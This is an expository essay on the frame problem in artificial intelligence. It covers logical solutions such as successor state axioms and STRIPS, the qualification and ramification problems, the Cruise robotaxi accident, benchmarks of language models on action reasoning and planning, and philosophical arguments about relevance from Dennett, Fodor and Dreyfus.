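1. The block starts out red, and someone paints it blue. The first half of the axiom makes it blue.
2. It is no longer red. The action was not painting it red, and although it was red before, the action was painting it a different colour.
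3. Someone moves it to the garden. Moving is not painting, so the first half of the axiom does not apply. In the second half, the block was already blue and nobody painted it another colour, so it is still blue.

A matching axiom for position implies that the block is in the garden. The proof uses only classical logic and no frame axioms. It needs a premise that actions with different names are different actions, since otherwise moving the block could be the same action as painting it. P and N must also never be true together, which is why the colour axiom includes d ≠ c. Without that condition, painting a block blue would both make it blue and stop it being blue.

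With 100 actions and 200 fluents, the programmer writes 200 successor state axioms, one for each fluent, and 100 precondition axioms, one for each action, stating when the action is possible. That is 300 axioms instead of almost 20,000. The premises about names would run to thousands of short statements if written out in full, but they follow a fixed pattern, so a program can generate them. The length of a successor state axiom grows with the number of actions that affect its fluent, and that number is usually small, so these axioms tend to be short too.

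The inertia in this solution differs from the default that people use. If the programmer later discovers the tub of paint, they cannot just add a premise but must rewrite the colour axiom, because it rules out any cause except painting. Reiter's method therefore stays within monotonic logic because it does not allow for the open-ended exceptions that made the law of inertia so hard to express.

### What "sometimes" concedes

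Reiter's full title describes the method as "A Simple Solution (Sometimes)", and the conditions under which it works are fairly strict. Brachman and Levesque (2003) explain in *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* that the effects of each action must be deterministic. Flipping a coin makes either "heads" or "tails" true but guarantees neither, so neither fits into P. The method also relies on the completeness assumption that the programmer has listed every way an action can change each fluent.

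In the basic situation calculus, every change must come from a named action, and actions happen one at a time. It cannot represent other people's unobserved actions or continuous processes such as a bath filling with water. Doherty, Łukaszewicz and Szałas (1996), in *Explaining Explanation Closure*, likewise describe the approach of Haas, Schubert and Reiter as one for worlds where actions happen in series and their effects are fully specified.

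On a road, things change without the car doing anything. A pedestrian keeps walking whatever the car does, but a program that knows only about the car's own actions will predict that the pedestrian stays in the same spot. Uber's software made a similar mistake in Tempe whenever it treated an unknown object as stationary. Brachman and Levesque note that researchers have extended the situation calculus to deal with many of these limits. However, each extension needs its own premises about who or what can cause a change.

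Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, distinguishes the representational frame problem, which is writing down what actions don't change, from the inferential frame problem, which is computing what stays the same when the program runs. Successor state axioms solve the representational problem. But to find out whether the block is still blue after 50 actions unrelated to colour, a program may have to apply the colour axiom 50 times, then do the same for every other fact its plan depends on.

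### Planners that build inertia in

Designers of planning programs had a practical way around both problems long before Reiter's paper. In *STRIPS*, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) described a planner for robots that move about and rearrange objects. They were dissatisfied with an earlier system by Cordell Green, which needed a special axiom to establish that objects stay put when the robot moves. In a long plan, that system might have to prove again after every movement that a box was still in place.

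In STRIPS, each action has a precondition, a list of facts to add and a list of facts to delete. Painting block A blue deletes its old colour from the program's record and adds the new one. The program leaves everything else unchanged. Inertia is therefore part of the procedure for updating the record, not a premise the program reasons with. The update takes very little computation because the work depends on what changes, not on the size of the world.

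Schubert later proved that this procedure can be logically sound, provided that suitable explanation-closure axioms are true of the world in question. However, the procedure does not check whether the lists are complete. Thielscher also notes that the early STRIPS approach suits only problems in which the program can have complete information about the state of the world. It therefore doesn't suit a delivery robot that does not know whether a door is open. Thielscher's fluent calculus is one attempt to handle such cases, by describing how each action changes a whole state while leaving some of that state unknown.

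Nilsson and Fikes also saw that some facts depend on others. A program may derive from the positions of two boxes that they are next to each other, but this stops being true when one moves. Their remedy was to store with each derived fact the basic facts it depends on, so that the program can detect when the derived fact is no longer supported.

Researchers also returned to defaults. In 1980 Reiter had proposed a "frame default" for inertia. If Alice was in the room before Bob came in, and it is consistent to assume that she is still there, the program concludes that she is. The Yale shooting problem cast doubt on all such methods, although Lifschitz points out that Hanks and McDermott had tested a version with an abnormality premise, not Reiter's own default. Researchers then found that they could write defaults as rules in logic programming, where a rule runs in one direction only. A rule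 that a shot from a loaded gun kills Fred lets the program reason from the loaded gun to his death, but not backwards from his survival to an unloaded gun, the step that produced the unwanted model.

By 2001 engineers had used the frame default in the RCS Advisor, a program for checking whether the Space Shuttle could still manoeuvre in orbit after several parts of its control system had failed. They preferred it to explanation closure because flipping a switch on the Shuttle had many indirect effects. With the default, they could describe only the switch's direct effects and let the program derive the indirect ones from a description of the system. Lifschitz says that extending explanation closure to such cases is not straightforward.

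### What the solution takes for granted

Shanahan concludes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the technical frame problem is "more-or-less solved". That seems right. Someone who knows the effects of the actions in a small domain can now describe them concisely, and a program can deduce what stays the same. Researchers who build systems without logical axioms do not encounter the technical problem in their daily work.

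The solution requires a finished list of actions, fluents and effects, but does not help the programmer draw one up. The choice of fluents affects whether inertia is a good assumption. It is a good assumption about a chair's colour, but if the programmer records each object's distance from the robot instead of its position, nearly every fact about the room changes whenever the robot takes a step. The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a related point about which properties should count. The precondition axioms also need care, since nobody can list everything that might stop an action from succeeding.

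Omissions also become more dangerous once the frame problem is solved. Under the original two rules, a program that lacked a premise about colour could not conclude anything about colour, and an engineer might notice the gap. But with Reiter's method, leaving out an effect amounts to adding a false premise that the effect never happens. If a programmer forgets that painting a red block blue stops it being red, the colour axiom lacks its final clause, and the program deduces that the block is both red and blue.

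Unlike that mistake, the office robot's error about the laptop is hard to spot. If the robot's axiom for position lists moving an object directly as the only cause of change, the program can validly prove that the laptop stayed where it was when the table moved.

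## Unlisted preconditions and indirect effects

Reiter's method needs complete lists of preconditions and effects, which nobody can write outside a small domain. It is impossible to list every condition an action needs in order to succeed, which is called the qualification problem. Effects are hard to list because many of them are indirect, like the laptop moving with the table, and this is called the ramification problem.

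McCarthy's 1980 paper *Circumscription* illustrates the qualification problem with a rowboat. To cross a river in one, a person needs oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken and fit each other. A programmer can keep adding conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and someone will still think of another. Carrying a cup with a spoon in it to the kitchen illustrates the ramification problem, because the spoon moves too, although the person acted only on the cup. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* gives a similar example, in which someone walks into a room and their shirt ends up there too.

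Carrying the cup raises both of these problems and the frame problem:

| Question about carrying the cup | Example of an answer | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| What does it need? | The handle must not come off | Qualification |
| What does it change indirectly? | The spoon is now in the kitchen | Ramification |
| What does it leave alone? | The saucer is still on the table | Frame |

### Assuming that nothing interferes

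Researchers usually handle the qualification problem with a default. In McCarthy's version, a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it. The program uses circumscription to conjecture that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the facts it has.

McCarthy applied the same idea to moving blocks. In the notation used earlier, with ∀ for "for every" and → for "if … then", the rule is

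∀z ¬prevents(z, move(x, y), s) → on(x, y, do(move(x, y), s))

In words, if nothing prevents the move, x ends up on y. A program that wants to put block A on block C can reason as follows:

1. Its facts mention three kinds of obstacle: one of the objects is not a block, one of them has something on top of it, or the object to be moved is too heavy.
2. By circumscription, it conjectures that there are no other obstacles.
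3. It establishes that A and C are blocks, that both have clear tops and that A is not too heavy.
4. It concludes that the move will work.

The third step is the weak point because the facts may not include A's weight. McCarthy lets the program conjecture that A is light enough, on the assumption that "if x were too heavy, the facts would establish it". This assumption is reasonable for a robot that weighs every block, but not for one without a scale. The default is therefore justified only for obstacles that the system can detect.

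McCarthy was aware of this limit. He imagined someone objecting to a river-crossing puzzle because the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it. People accept by convention that a puzzle has no unmentioned obstacles. McCarthy wrote that this is only a hypothesis at a real river, and that a cautious program might look for more facts before acting on it.

Some researchers suggested using probabilities instead of defaults. McCarthy replied that people think of the normal crossing first and usually never consider sea monsters, so they have no list of possibilities to assign probabilities to. This is a good reply about where the list comes from, but a default leads to the same conclusion whether a mistake would drop a block or kill someone. A program with even rough probabilities could require more evidence when a mistake would be worse.

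Defaults make a program easier to extend. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a programmer can keep the rule that turning the ignition key starts the car and add exceptions as they come up. The encyclopedia also criticizes the standard methods for describing failure crudely, because they do not distinguish an action that nobody could attempt, such as boarding a plane in London while in Sydney, from one that a person could attempt and fail at, such as withdrawing more money than they have. The difference matters for a robot because a failed attempt can leave things worse than before.

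### Deriving indirect effects

To derive indirect effects, a programmer can write state constraints, which are laws that hold in every situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example by Fangzhen Lin, in which a suitcase is open exactly when both of its locks are open. Suppose the left lock is already open and someone opens the right one. By inertia alone, the suitcase would stay closed, so the program needs a way to override inertia.

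The constraint alone does not determine the outcome. It would hold if the suitcase opened, but also if the suitcase stayed closed and the left lock snapped shut. Each outcome involves one extra change, so, as in the Yale shooting problem, preferring fewer changes does not rule out either one.

McIlraith (1997), in *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)*, found three such outcomes in a simplified power plant. Under one constraint, water enters a tank called the header if the pump is on and both the pump and the power supply are working normally. When someone turns on the pump, the constraint would hold if water entered the header, but also if the pump or the power supply broke at that moment. McIlraith gave the constraint a causal direction, so that turning on the pump can change the flow of water but cannot break the pump or the power supply. Thielscher (1997), in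 *Ramification and Causality*, also proposed one-way causal relations between effects.

McIlraith then showed how to compile such constraints into successor state axioms automatically. The result for the spoon might look like this, where Moved(x, p, a, s) is short for "action a moves x to p, or moves something that x is in to p":

At(x, p, do(a, s)) ≡ Moved(x, p, a, s) ∨ (At(x, p, s) ∧ ¬∃q (Moved(x, q, a, s) ∧ q ≠ p))

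After an action, an object is at place p exactly when the action moved it there, directly or inside something else, or it was already there and the action did not move it elsewhere. Under this rule, carrying the cup to the kitchen also moves the spoon in it but leaves the saucer behind. A similar clause for objects resting on other objects would correct the robot's record of the laptop.

McIlraith's procedure works only if the dependencies between facts do not form a loop. Two meshed gears would violate this condition, since turning either one turns the other. *The Ramification Problem in the Event Calculus* also describes indirect effects as particularly difficult when they interact and spread instantly.

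Someone must also decide whether each constraint is a precondition or describes an indirect effect. In the power plant, the pump cannot be on while someone is filling the header by hand. McIlraith treats this as a precondition, so nobody can turn on the pump during manual filling. But the same constraint could instead mean that turning on the pump stops the manual filling, and only a person who knows the plant can say which reading is right.

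Even a perfect set of laws needs correct facts. If the program has no record that the spoon is in the cup, the axiom implies that the spoon stayed on the table.

### The Cruise accident

The Cruise taxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco had incorrect facts of this kind. Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the two into one timeline and added safety lessons, which were outside the scope of both firms' work. Koopman warns that parts of Exponent's analysis are heavily redacted and that Cruise, which commissioned the work, wanted to regain public trust.

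On the evening of 2 October 2023, the taxi began braking only a quarter of a second before it struck the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel ran over her. The software used its tracking of nearby objects from just before the impact to work out which part of the car had been hit. But the laser sensors detected little of her except one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact.

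Because the software had concluded that this was a side collision, it ordered the taxi to stop in the outermost lane, away from traffic. For a frontal collision, it would have ordered an emergency stop. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, but the lane's edge was mislabelled on its map, so the software did not accept the position. After standing still for about a twentieth of a second, the taxi drove another 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph with the pedestrian underneath. It stopped because one wheel had turned out of step with the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

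Exponent identified the software's false detection of a side collision as the root cause of this second movement. This was partly a failure of perception, because the software would have ordered an emergency stop if it had correctly located the impact. It also lost track of where she was. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not track them. Classifying her as a person was not the problem, because after a collision the software treated any object other than a vehicle as a possible person.

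Better perception would have helped, but a human driver could not have seen under the car either. Exponent concluded that an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating. The accident therefore also shows the qualification problem. Pulling over safely has many preconditions, including that nobody is under the car. The taxi pulled over because its software had found no reason to stay where it was. As with the conjecture that a block is light enough, acting on that basis was safe only if the system would have detected an obstacle, but the taxi's sensors had blind spots near and under the car.

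The ramification problem describes the injury better than its cause. A rule that anyone caught under the taxi moves with it would have been useless unless the software had also registered that someone was there. The frame problem describes the cause better. Koopman says that the taxi acted as if it had forgotten the pedestrian, although it had tracked her until shortly before the impact. Simple inertia would not have fixed this, because the software would have assumed she was still at her last tracked position, when the other car, a Nissan, had thrown her somewhere else. The software needed to draw the weaker conclusion that she was still nearby.

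Koopman in effect recommends reversing the default, so that after a collision the car stays still until the system knows where every vulnerable person is, including anyone who might be underneath. It should also wait briefly for remote staff, who in this case connected within five seconds, when the taxi was already moving. This would leave more cars blocking traffic, for which Cruise had already faced heavy criticism, but a blocked lane matters little when the alternative may be driving over someone. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 vehicles.

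### How language models reason about actions

Language models do not need a programmer to write axioms, and their training text contains a great deal about spoons, boats and people under cars. Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, tested whether they can track the consequences of actions. ProRAC is a method in which a language model does all the work in three steps:

1. It extracts the starting state, the list of actions and the question from a problem written in English.
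2. It applies the actions one at a time. Each call to the model includes the current state, one action and a handwritten description of what every action needs and does. The model checks whether the action is possible, then writes out the new state of every object.
3. It answers the question from the final state.

Wu and Liu tried this with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, all from 2024, on three existing sets of problems. The easiest, TRAC, is about stacking blocks and has at most five actions per problem. When asked directly, GPT-4o-mini correctly answered 73% of the questions about whether actions were possible. With ProRAC, all three models scored 100% on every TRAC task.

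The results were more mixed on ActionReasoningBench, where problems have up to 19 actions. In a domain called Mystery, GPT-4o's score on questions about effects rose from 46% to 91%, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 52% to 100%. Two worked examples in the prompt were enough to bring DeepSeek-V3 to 91%, so much of its gain did not require the full method. GPT-4o-mini often did worse with ProRAC, perhaps because a small model makes more mistakes at each step and later steps build on them. Wu and Liu also found many wrong answers in the benchmark's answer key. They corrected those they noticed but could not check every problem.

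They then sorted the models' errors under the three classical problems:

- **Frame problem:** a model changed the state of an object that the action did not affect, or failed to update one that it did.
- **Ramification problem:** after moving a block to the table, a model failed to notice that the block underneath now had a clear top.
- **Qualification problem:** a model did not recognise that an action's preconditions were met, or invented extra ones.

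These labels usefully describe the errors, but they stretch the original problems. The qualification problem arises because nobody can list every precondition, whereas ProRAC's prompts listed all the relevant ones. A model that ignores listed preconditions therefore has a different fault from a programmer who cannot list them all. A model that invents preconditions resembles the person who worries about sea monsters in McCarthy's puzzle, though some of that worry would be sensible in a real boat. Wu and Liu acknowledge that their problems all come from artificial "toy" domains.

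More recent models still make some of these errors, though less often. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, 2026) tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B could work out the next state or the legal moves from a game's formal rules. Three of the four generally did well, but performance fell as the number of moves increased. The errors included invented rules and superfluous facts about the state.

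Writing out the state seems to help because a model acts on what it has just written. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested this with an agent that could move a file, using pairs of histories where the file ended up either locked or unlocked. When the agent wrote its own reasoning first, it moved the file in 4 of the locked histories and 37 of the unlocked ones. When the researchers replaced its reasoning in the locked histories with reasoning written for the unlocked ones, it moved the file in 39 of them. The agent followed the reasoning even though the history still showed that the file was locked, so one wrong line about the current state can matter more than a correct record of how it came about.

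Planning requires a model to find a list of actions itself, as well as track it. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) presents evidence that reasoning about single actions and reasoning about which states are reachable are separate abilities in language models. Both have improved enough for the best models to compete with specialised planning programs. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new tasks in eight domains for *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* and counted only plans that passed an automatic checker. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best of three conventional planners solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per task.

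To test whether the models relied on familiar words, the researchers replaced every name with a random string. GPT-5's score fell to 152 tasks, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the domains from their structure, so it may have drawn on similar tasks in its training data. In the other four, which it never identified, it solved only seven fewer tasks than with the original names. Its performance was also uneven across domains. It solved 16 of 45 tasks about planetary rovers, while one conventional planner solved 34. Unlike conventional planners, a language model doesn't guarantee that its plan is valid, so someone has to run the checker.

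Agents do less well when they must find the right tools among a very large number. On *PlanBench-XL* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 77% accuracy and GPT-5.4 reached 52%. The newer Gemini 4 and GPT-6.2 Astra may do better.

The 360 planning tasks come with written preconditions and effects for every action, so they do not test the qualification problem. The checker compares a plan only with the description of the world, so it would approve a plan to cross the river in a leaking boat if the description did not mention leaks. A test of the qualification problem has to leave an important condition unstated, as in the question of whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash.

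## Relevance as a philosophical problem

To answer the car wash question, a person has to notice, among the thousands of facts they know about cars, that a car must be at the car wash to get clean. The relevance problem is how a reasoner finds the facts that matter without examining all those that do not. It is broader than the frame problem in logic because it arises in every kind of thinking, not just thinking about the effects of actions. Many philosophers still call it the frame problem because the puzzle about frame axioms led them to it.

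### Dennett's three robots

In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett tells a story about a robot, R1, whose spare battery is in a locked room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon. R1 finds the key, works out that pulling the wagon out will bring the battery with it, and does so. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 has a record of this but never infers that the bomb will also come out, and the bomb goes off.

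The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of a plan before acting on it. It proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb explodes just as the robot starts to prove that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels on the wagon. The next robot, R2D1, can label each implication as relevant or irrelevant. It sits outside the room, and when the designers shout at it to do something, it replies that it is busy ignoring thousands of irrelevant implications, and the bomb goes off again.

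R1 failed to infer that the bomb would move with the wagon. This is an example of the ramification problem, and a rule that things on a wagon move with it would have been enough to fix it. R1D1 could derive such implications, but it derived too many others first. R2D1 may have labelled every implication correctly and still failed, because a robot that must examine an implication to ignore it saves no time. Labelling a million implications at a thousand a second would take it nearly 17 minutes.

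More knowledge would not have helped R1D1. Dennett imagines that it knows the exact probability of everything it could detect. The wheels will make a noise with probability 0.7864, there will be no live elephants in the room with probability 0.999996, and the bomb will stay on the moving wagon with probability 0.997. Only the last fact matters, but R1D1 can't tell that from its probability. The relevance problem therefore differs from the problem of induction, which is how past experience can justify expectations about the future. An agent with perfect expectations would still have to find the right one in time. Dennett gives the example of a walking encyclopedia, which will walk over a cliff unless it can find what it knows about cliffs when it needs it.

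Adding statements about relevance to a deductive program does not solve this either. Classical logic is monotonic, so the program can still derive all the useless theorems. With the added statements, it can also derive that these theorems are useless, as the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky pointed out in a passage Dennett quotes.

In *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985), McCarthy replied that he wanted to keep the name "frame problem" for the narrow problem, which he considered essentially solved, and find another for the wider one. He also thought the encyclopedia metaphor was defective. An encyclopedia can do nothing by itself, "not even walk", so a robot also needs a mechanism that uses its knowledge to conclude what to do. McCarthy had proposed such a reasoning program in 1958, but he admitted that nobody had built one and that the difficulties were poorly understood. His correction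 is fair, but it doesn't solve Dennett's problem, because the missing mechanism would have to find the relevant facts.

### Representing relevance and computing it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates an epistemological question about relevance from a computational one. The epistemological question is how a set of sentence-like facts could capture what is relevant, given that this depends on the situation and that anything might turn out to matter. The computational question is how a program could confine its reasoning to what is relevant and finish in a reasonable time. Someone could answer either question without answering the other. For example, a very fast computer might check every fact in R1D1's memory in a millisecond but have no criterion for which ones matter. It is also possible that a perfect definition of relevance would take too long to apply.

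The epistemological question is hard because a fact can matter in one situation and not in another. When a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard to make tea, it matters that the cup is now easier to fill. When the robot is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf under the cup is now exposed. Gryz (2013), in *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, varies the bomb story in the same way. If the battery were on the floor, the robot could pick it up and ignore what was on the wagon. If it were −100°C outside, the cold would freeze the bomb and make it safe to pull the wagon out, so the temperature, which the robot had no earlier reason to consider, would determine whether the plan was safe.

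Drew McDermott, who had helped to devise the Yale shooting problem, called a common answer to the computational question the "sleeping dog" strategy. Like STRIPS, the program updates only what an action changes and leaves everything else as it was. This is fast, but R1 in effect updated the battery's position and not the bomb's. The rule about wagons would prevent this, but only because a person has already worked out what is relevant.

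### Fodor's argument

The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought the difficulty came from the nature of thought. *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1985) contrasts thinking with "encapsulated" processes, which can use only limited information. If a trusted friend jabs a finger towards your eye, you blink, because the reflex has no access to what you know about your friend. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length still look unequal after you have measured them. Thinking is not encapsulated, since a chess player's next move may depend on the position, on beliefs about the opponent, or on a wish to lose.

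His case against explaining such thinking as computation runs roughly as follows:

1. Anything a person knows may bear on anything else they are trying to decide.
2. Nobody can therefore draw a fixed boundary in advance around the information that a decision should use.
3. A computation can finish in a reasonable time only if it works within such a boundary.
4. Ordinary computation therefore cannot do what human thinking does.

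Fodor supports the first premise with an analogy to science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), he held that botany could in principle constrain astronomy if someone thought of a way to connect them. He also held that the simplicity and plausibility of a hypothesis depend on how it fits with everything else a person believes, so a reasoner cannot judge either from only a few beliefs.

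In *So How Does the Mind Work*, the psychologist Steven Pinker objects that Fodor is comparing machines with what the scientific community has achieved over millennia, which is very different from what common sense achieves. The objection has some force, since making a sandwich doesn't require connecting botany with astronomy. But everyday decisions sometimes depend on facts from unexpected places, as with the frozen bomb. The first premise therefore seems true in the weak sense that any fact might occasionally matter, although most hardly ever do.

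The third premise is more doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the philosopher Richard Samuels with the point that a system can have access to everything it knows without examining all of it. To be feasible, a computation must avoid exhaustive search, but it does not need a boundary on the information it can access. A search engine, for example, uses an index to find the pages that mention both "banana" and "mandolin" among billions in a fraction of a second.

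In that example, however, a person chose the two words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore replies on Fodor's behalf that the mystery is how a system could work out that bananas and mandolins were relevant to its task. This is a good question, but it is weaker than the original argument, which was meant to show that computation could not identify what is relevant. People find relevant facts quickly enough to survive, so some physical process can do it, even if it is not the kind of computation Fodor had in mind.

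Fodor also asked how a robot could be sure that it had revised every belief its action affected. He called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". A common reply appeals to bounded rationality, Herbert Simon's idea that people have limited time and memory, so they use shortcuts and settle for good enough decisions. People often miss consequences that they had enough information to foresee, and a robot need not do better. Dennett adds that people may avoid disaster more by checking their progress as they go than by planning well.

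This answers the demand for certainty, but a shortcut still has to leave out the right things. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, argues that reducing the search is useful only if relevance guides the reduction. If R1D1 considered 100 of its million implications at random, for example, its chance of including the one about the bomb would be 1 in 10,000. Minsky and Roger Schank proposed guiding the search with stored outlines of typical situations. An outline for making a snack, for instance, would specify what a program should attend to during that task. Fodor dismissed such devices as "jumped-up habits". Dennett was less scornful but thought they would work only while events followed the outline, which makes them another source of brittleness. The program must also recognise the situation to pick the right outline.

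### Dreyfus's regress of contexts

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI since the 1960s, argued that a program trying to recognise a situation faces an infinite regress. The program can identify two dots in a picture as eyes only if it has already recognised a face. It can recognise the face only by distinguishing features such as hair from shadows and highlights, which requires a broader context, such as a home, where people are likely to be. But it can recognise the home only by its relevant features, which it must pick out in a broader context still.

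Wheeler traces this regress to the assumption that a program starts with data that have no significance of their own. A stored rule has to supply the significance. But the rule is another stored item, so the program needs a further rule for when to apply it. Philosophers Terence Horgan and John Tienson describe a related problem. A program cannot determine whether a fact is relevant before retrieving it, but if it retrieves facts first and checks their relevance afterwards, it spends its time on irrelevant facts, as R2D1 did.

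The regress ends if some mechanism responds to a situation without consulting a rule about when to respond. Wheeler's example is a robot that Barbara Webb built to model how a female cricket finds a mate:

1. A male's song makes the female's nearer eardrum vibrate more strongly.
2. Two nerve cells, one for each ear, connect the eardrums to her movements, and she moves towards the side with the stronger vibration.
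3. The activity of these cells fades at a rate that matches the rhythm of the male's song, so sounds with another rhythm do not produce the movement.

The robot needs no list of irrelevant sounds, because those sounds don't make it move. Unlike R2D1, it can ignore what is irrelevant without doing any work.

Dreyfus thought that escaping the regress meant giving up internal representations altogether. Wheeler disagrees and describes another robot, built by Franceschini and colleagues, that steers towards a light while avoiding obstacles. It builds a temporary map of the obstacles it has just detected, uses it to choose its next direction, and then makes a new map. Each map contains only what the next movement requires, so the robot does not have to search a general record of the world for what matters.

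Each of these robots deals with one kind of situation. Wheeler distinguishes the intra-context problem of acting well within a context from the inter-context problem of coping with an open-ended range of contexts. For the second problem, he proposes systems in which each part continually influences and responds to many others. That could make a system flexible, but a designer would still need to know how to make those influences lead to the relevant fact. Dreyfus had a similar complaint about early situated robots, which responded to fixed features of their surroundings and not to changes in what those features meant; a cricket robot, for example, would presumably walk towards a loudspeaker that played the right song.

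According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars suggested in 2005 that the brain instead divides the work of judging relevance among many specialist processes running in parallel. A shared "global workspace" then combines their contributions in sequence. In R1's case, a process that specializes in hazards could respond to the plan to move the wagon while another worked on rescuing the battery, and no central process would need to go through every fact. This could plausibly avoid R2D1's delay. But several processes may respond at once, so the system needs a good way to choose between them, and it could miss a hazard that none of them covers.

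### Fridgeons

Fodor had a separate objection to the law of inertia. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is on. When he switches the fridge off, every particle in the universe stops being a fridgeon, so a trivial action changes a huge number of facts. Whether most facts stay the same after an action therefore depends on which properties someone counts.

Logic can handle fridgeons easily. One rule states that a particle is a fridgeon exactly when the fridge is on, and a program can derive the rest. Fodor's point is that nothing in logic excludes such properties, and inertia is a sensible assumption only if they are excluded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", a word that applies to green things before a certain date and to blue things after it. Every green emerald examined before that date is also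 grue, so the evidence seems to support "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green".

Gryz replies that the point does not depend on strange properties. The location of an elementary particle is a natural property, and it changes even more often than Fodor switches his fridge on or off. People leave it out of their plans because it is irrelevant to nearly everything they do. On this view, the fridgeon objection is the relevance problem applied to the choice of properties. An engineer can choose properties for a particular task, but a proof that uses them cannot show that they are the right ones.

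### Whether neural networks escape

These arguments mainly concern programs that store facts as sentences. Neural networks do not store facts this way, but the problem may arise for them too, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which cites Haselager and van Rappard's *Connectionism, Systematicity, and the Frame Problem* (1998) and Samuels's *Classical Computationalism and the Many Problems of Cognitive Relevance* (2010).

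Wheeler gives one reason to agree. He says researchers who built neural networks had usually avoided the problem the same way as those who wrote symbolic programs, by working in small, closed worlds. Designers could identify in advance every context that might arise and everything that might matter in it. Success in such a world is weak evidence of a system's ability to find what matters in an open one.

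That was a fair criticism in 2008, but developers now train language models on text about almost every subject, without listing the contexts in advance. Most of these models also use a mechanism called attention, which determines how much each part of the input contributes to the processing of another part. The model calculates a score for each part, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If the scores are s₁, s₂ and so on, the weight of part i is

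wᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

where e is about 2.718. Suppose that a model is processing the plan to pull out the wagon and gives the bomb a score of 4, the door 1 and the colour of the walls 0. The bomb's weight is 54.6 divided by 58.3, or about 0.94, while the door gets about 0.05 and the walls about 0.02. The next step of the calculation therefore draws mostly on the bomb. Nobody writes a rule about bombs. Training adjusts the connection strengths that produce the scores, because the model predicts text better when it gives more weight to useful words. Real models do this with words or pieces of words, many times over, so a single high weight does not prove that a word decided the answer.

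This is a good practical answer to the computational question. Like R2D1, the model examines irrelevant items, but scoring an item takes a few multiplications instead of a proof, and a computer can calculate many scores at once. An input of 1,000 words contains about 500,000 pairs of words, which modern hardware can handle easily. What the model learned in training is in the connection strengths that carry out the calculation, so the model does not have to search through a list for it. Learning also weakens Dreyfus's regress, because a network trained on pictures can combine weak evidence for eyes, hair and a head in one calculation without identifying any of them first.

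But nothing guarantees that the learned weights will favour the right facts in an unfamiliar case. The models that failed the puzzle about Alice's brother had been given every number they needed. Attention also covers only what is in the input. An agent has to decide which files to open and whom to ask, and a warning in a file it never opens gets no weight. Language models have made it much harder to argue that machines cannot find relevant facts, but people who rely on these models still need to know how often they miss one.

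### A benchmark based on the philosophical problems

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tried to measure this with written scenarios. The symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols in a formal system get their meaning if the system only relates them to other symbols. Oka wrote one prompt for each problem and ran each prompt five times on 12 models, one of which was tested in two versions. The prompts were zero-shot, meaning they contained no worked examples.

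In the frame problem prompt, the model acts as a guide in a city where ten things are happening. For example, mimosa is in bloom, a shopping mall is giving away ice cream, trains are running late and an apartment building could collapse at any moment. A visitor wants to go to the library. The model has to state which facts affect the route and which it can ignore, then suggest a route. It also has to revise the plan because a path near the café has closed and the visitor wants to take a train to a museum afterwards.

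The other prompt describes an imaginary object called a "kluben", which is warm, soft and elastic and absorbs light. The model has to invent a story about it, describe what its emotions would be like, and explain how its warmth relates to its absorption of light.

ChatGPT-4o scored all the answers on six criteria, for a maximum of 60 points. These were some of the averages:

| Model | Frame problem | Symbol grounding |
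|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT o3 | 53.6 | 56.6 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 47.0 | 53.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 44.6 | 54.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0 | 48.4 |
| Phi-3 | 28.0 | 46.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 27.8 | 50.2 |
| Phi-3, compressed | 19.0 | 41.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 1.8 | 21.2 |

Oka concludes that some closed models are beginning to show substantial ability on both problems. The open models did worse, but the largest had fewer than four billion parameters, so the results do not show that open models in general are weak. The tests also predate Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, which would probably do better, although o3 had already left little room for improvement.

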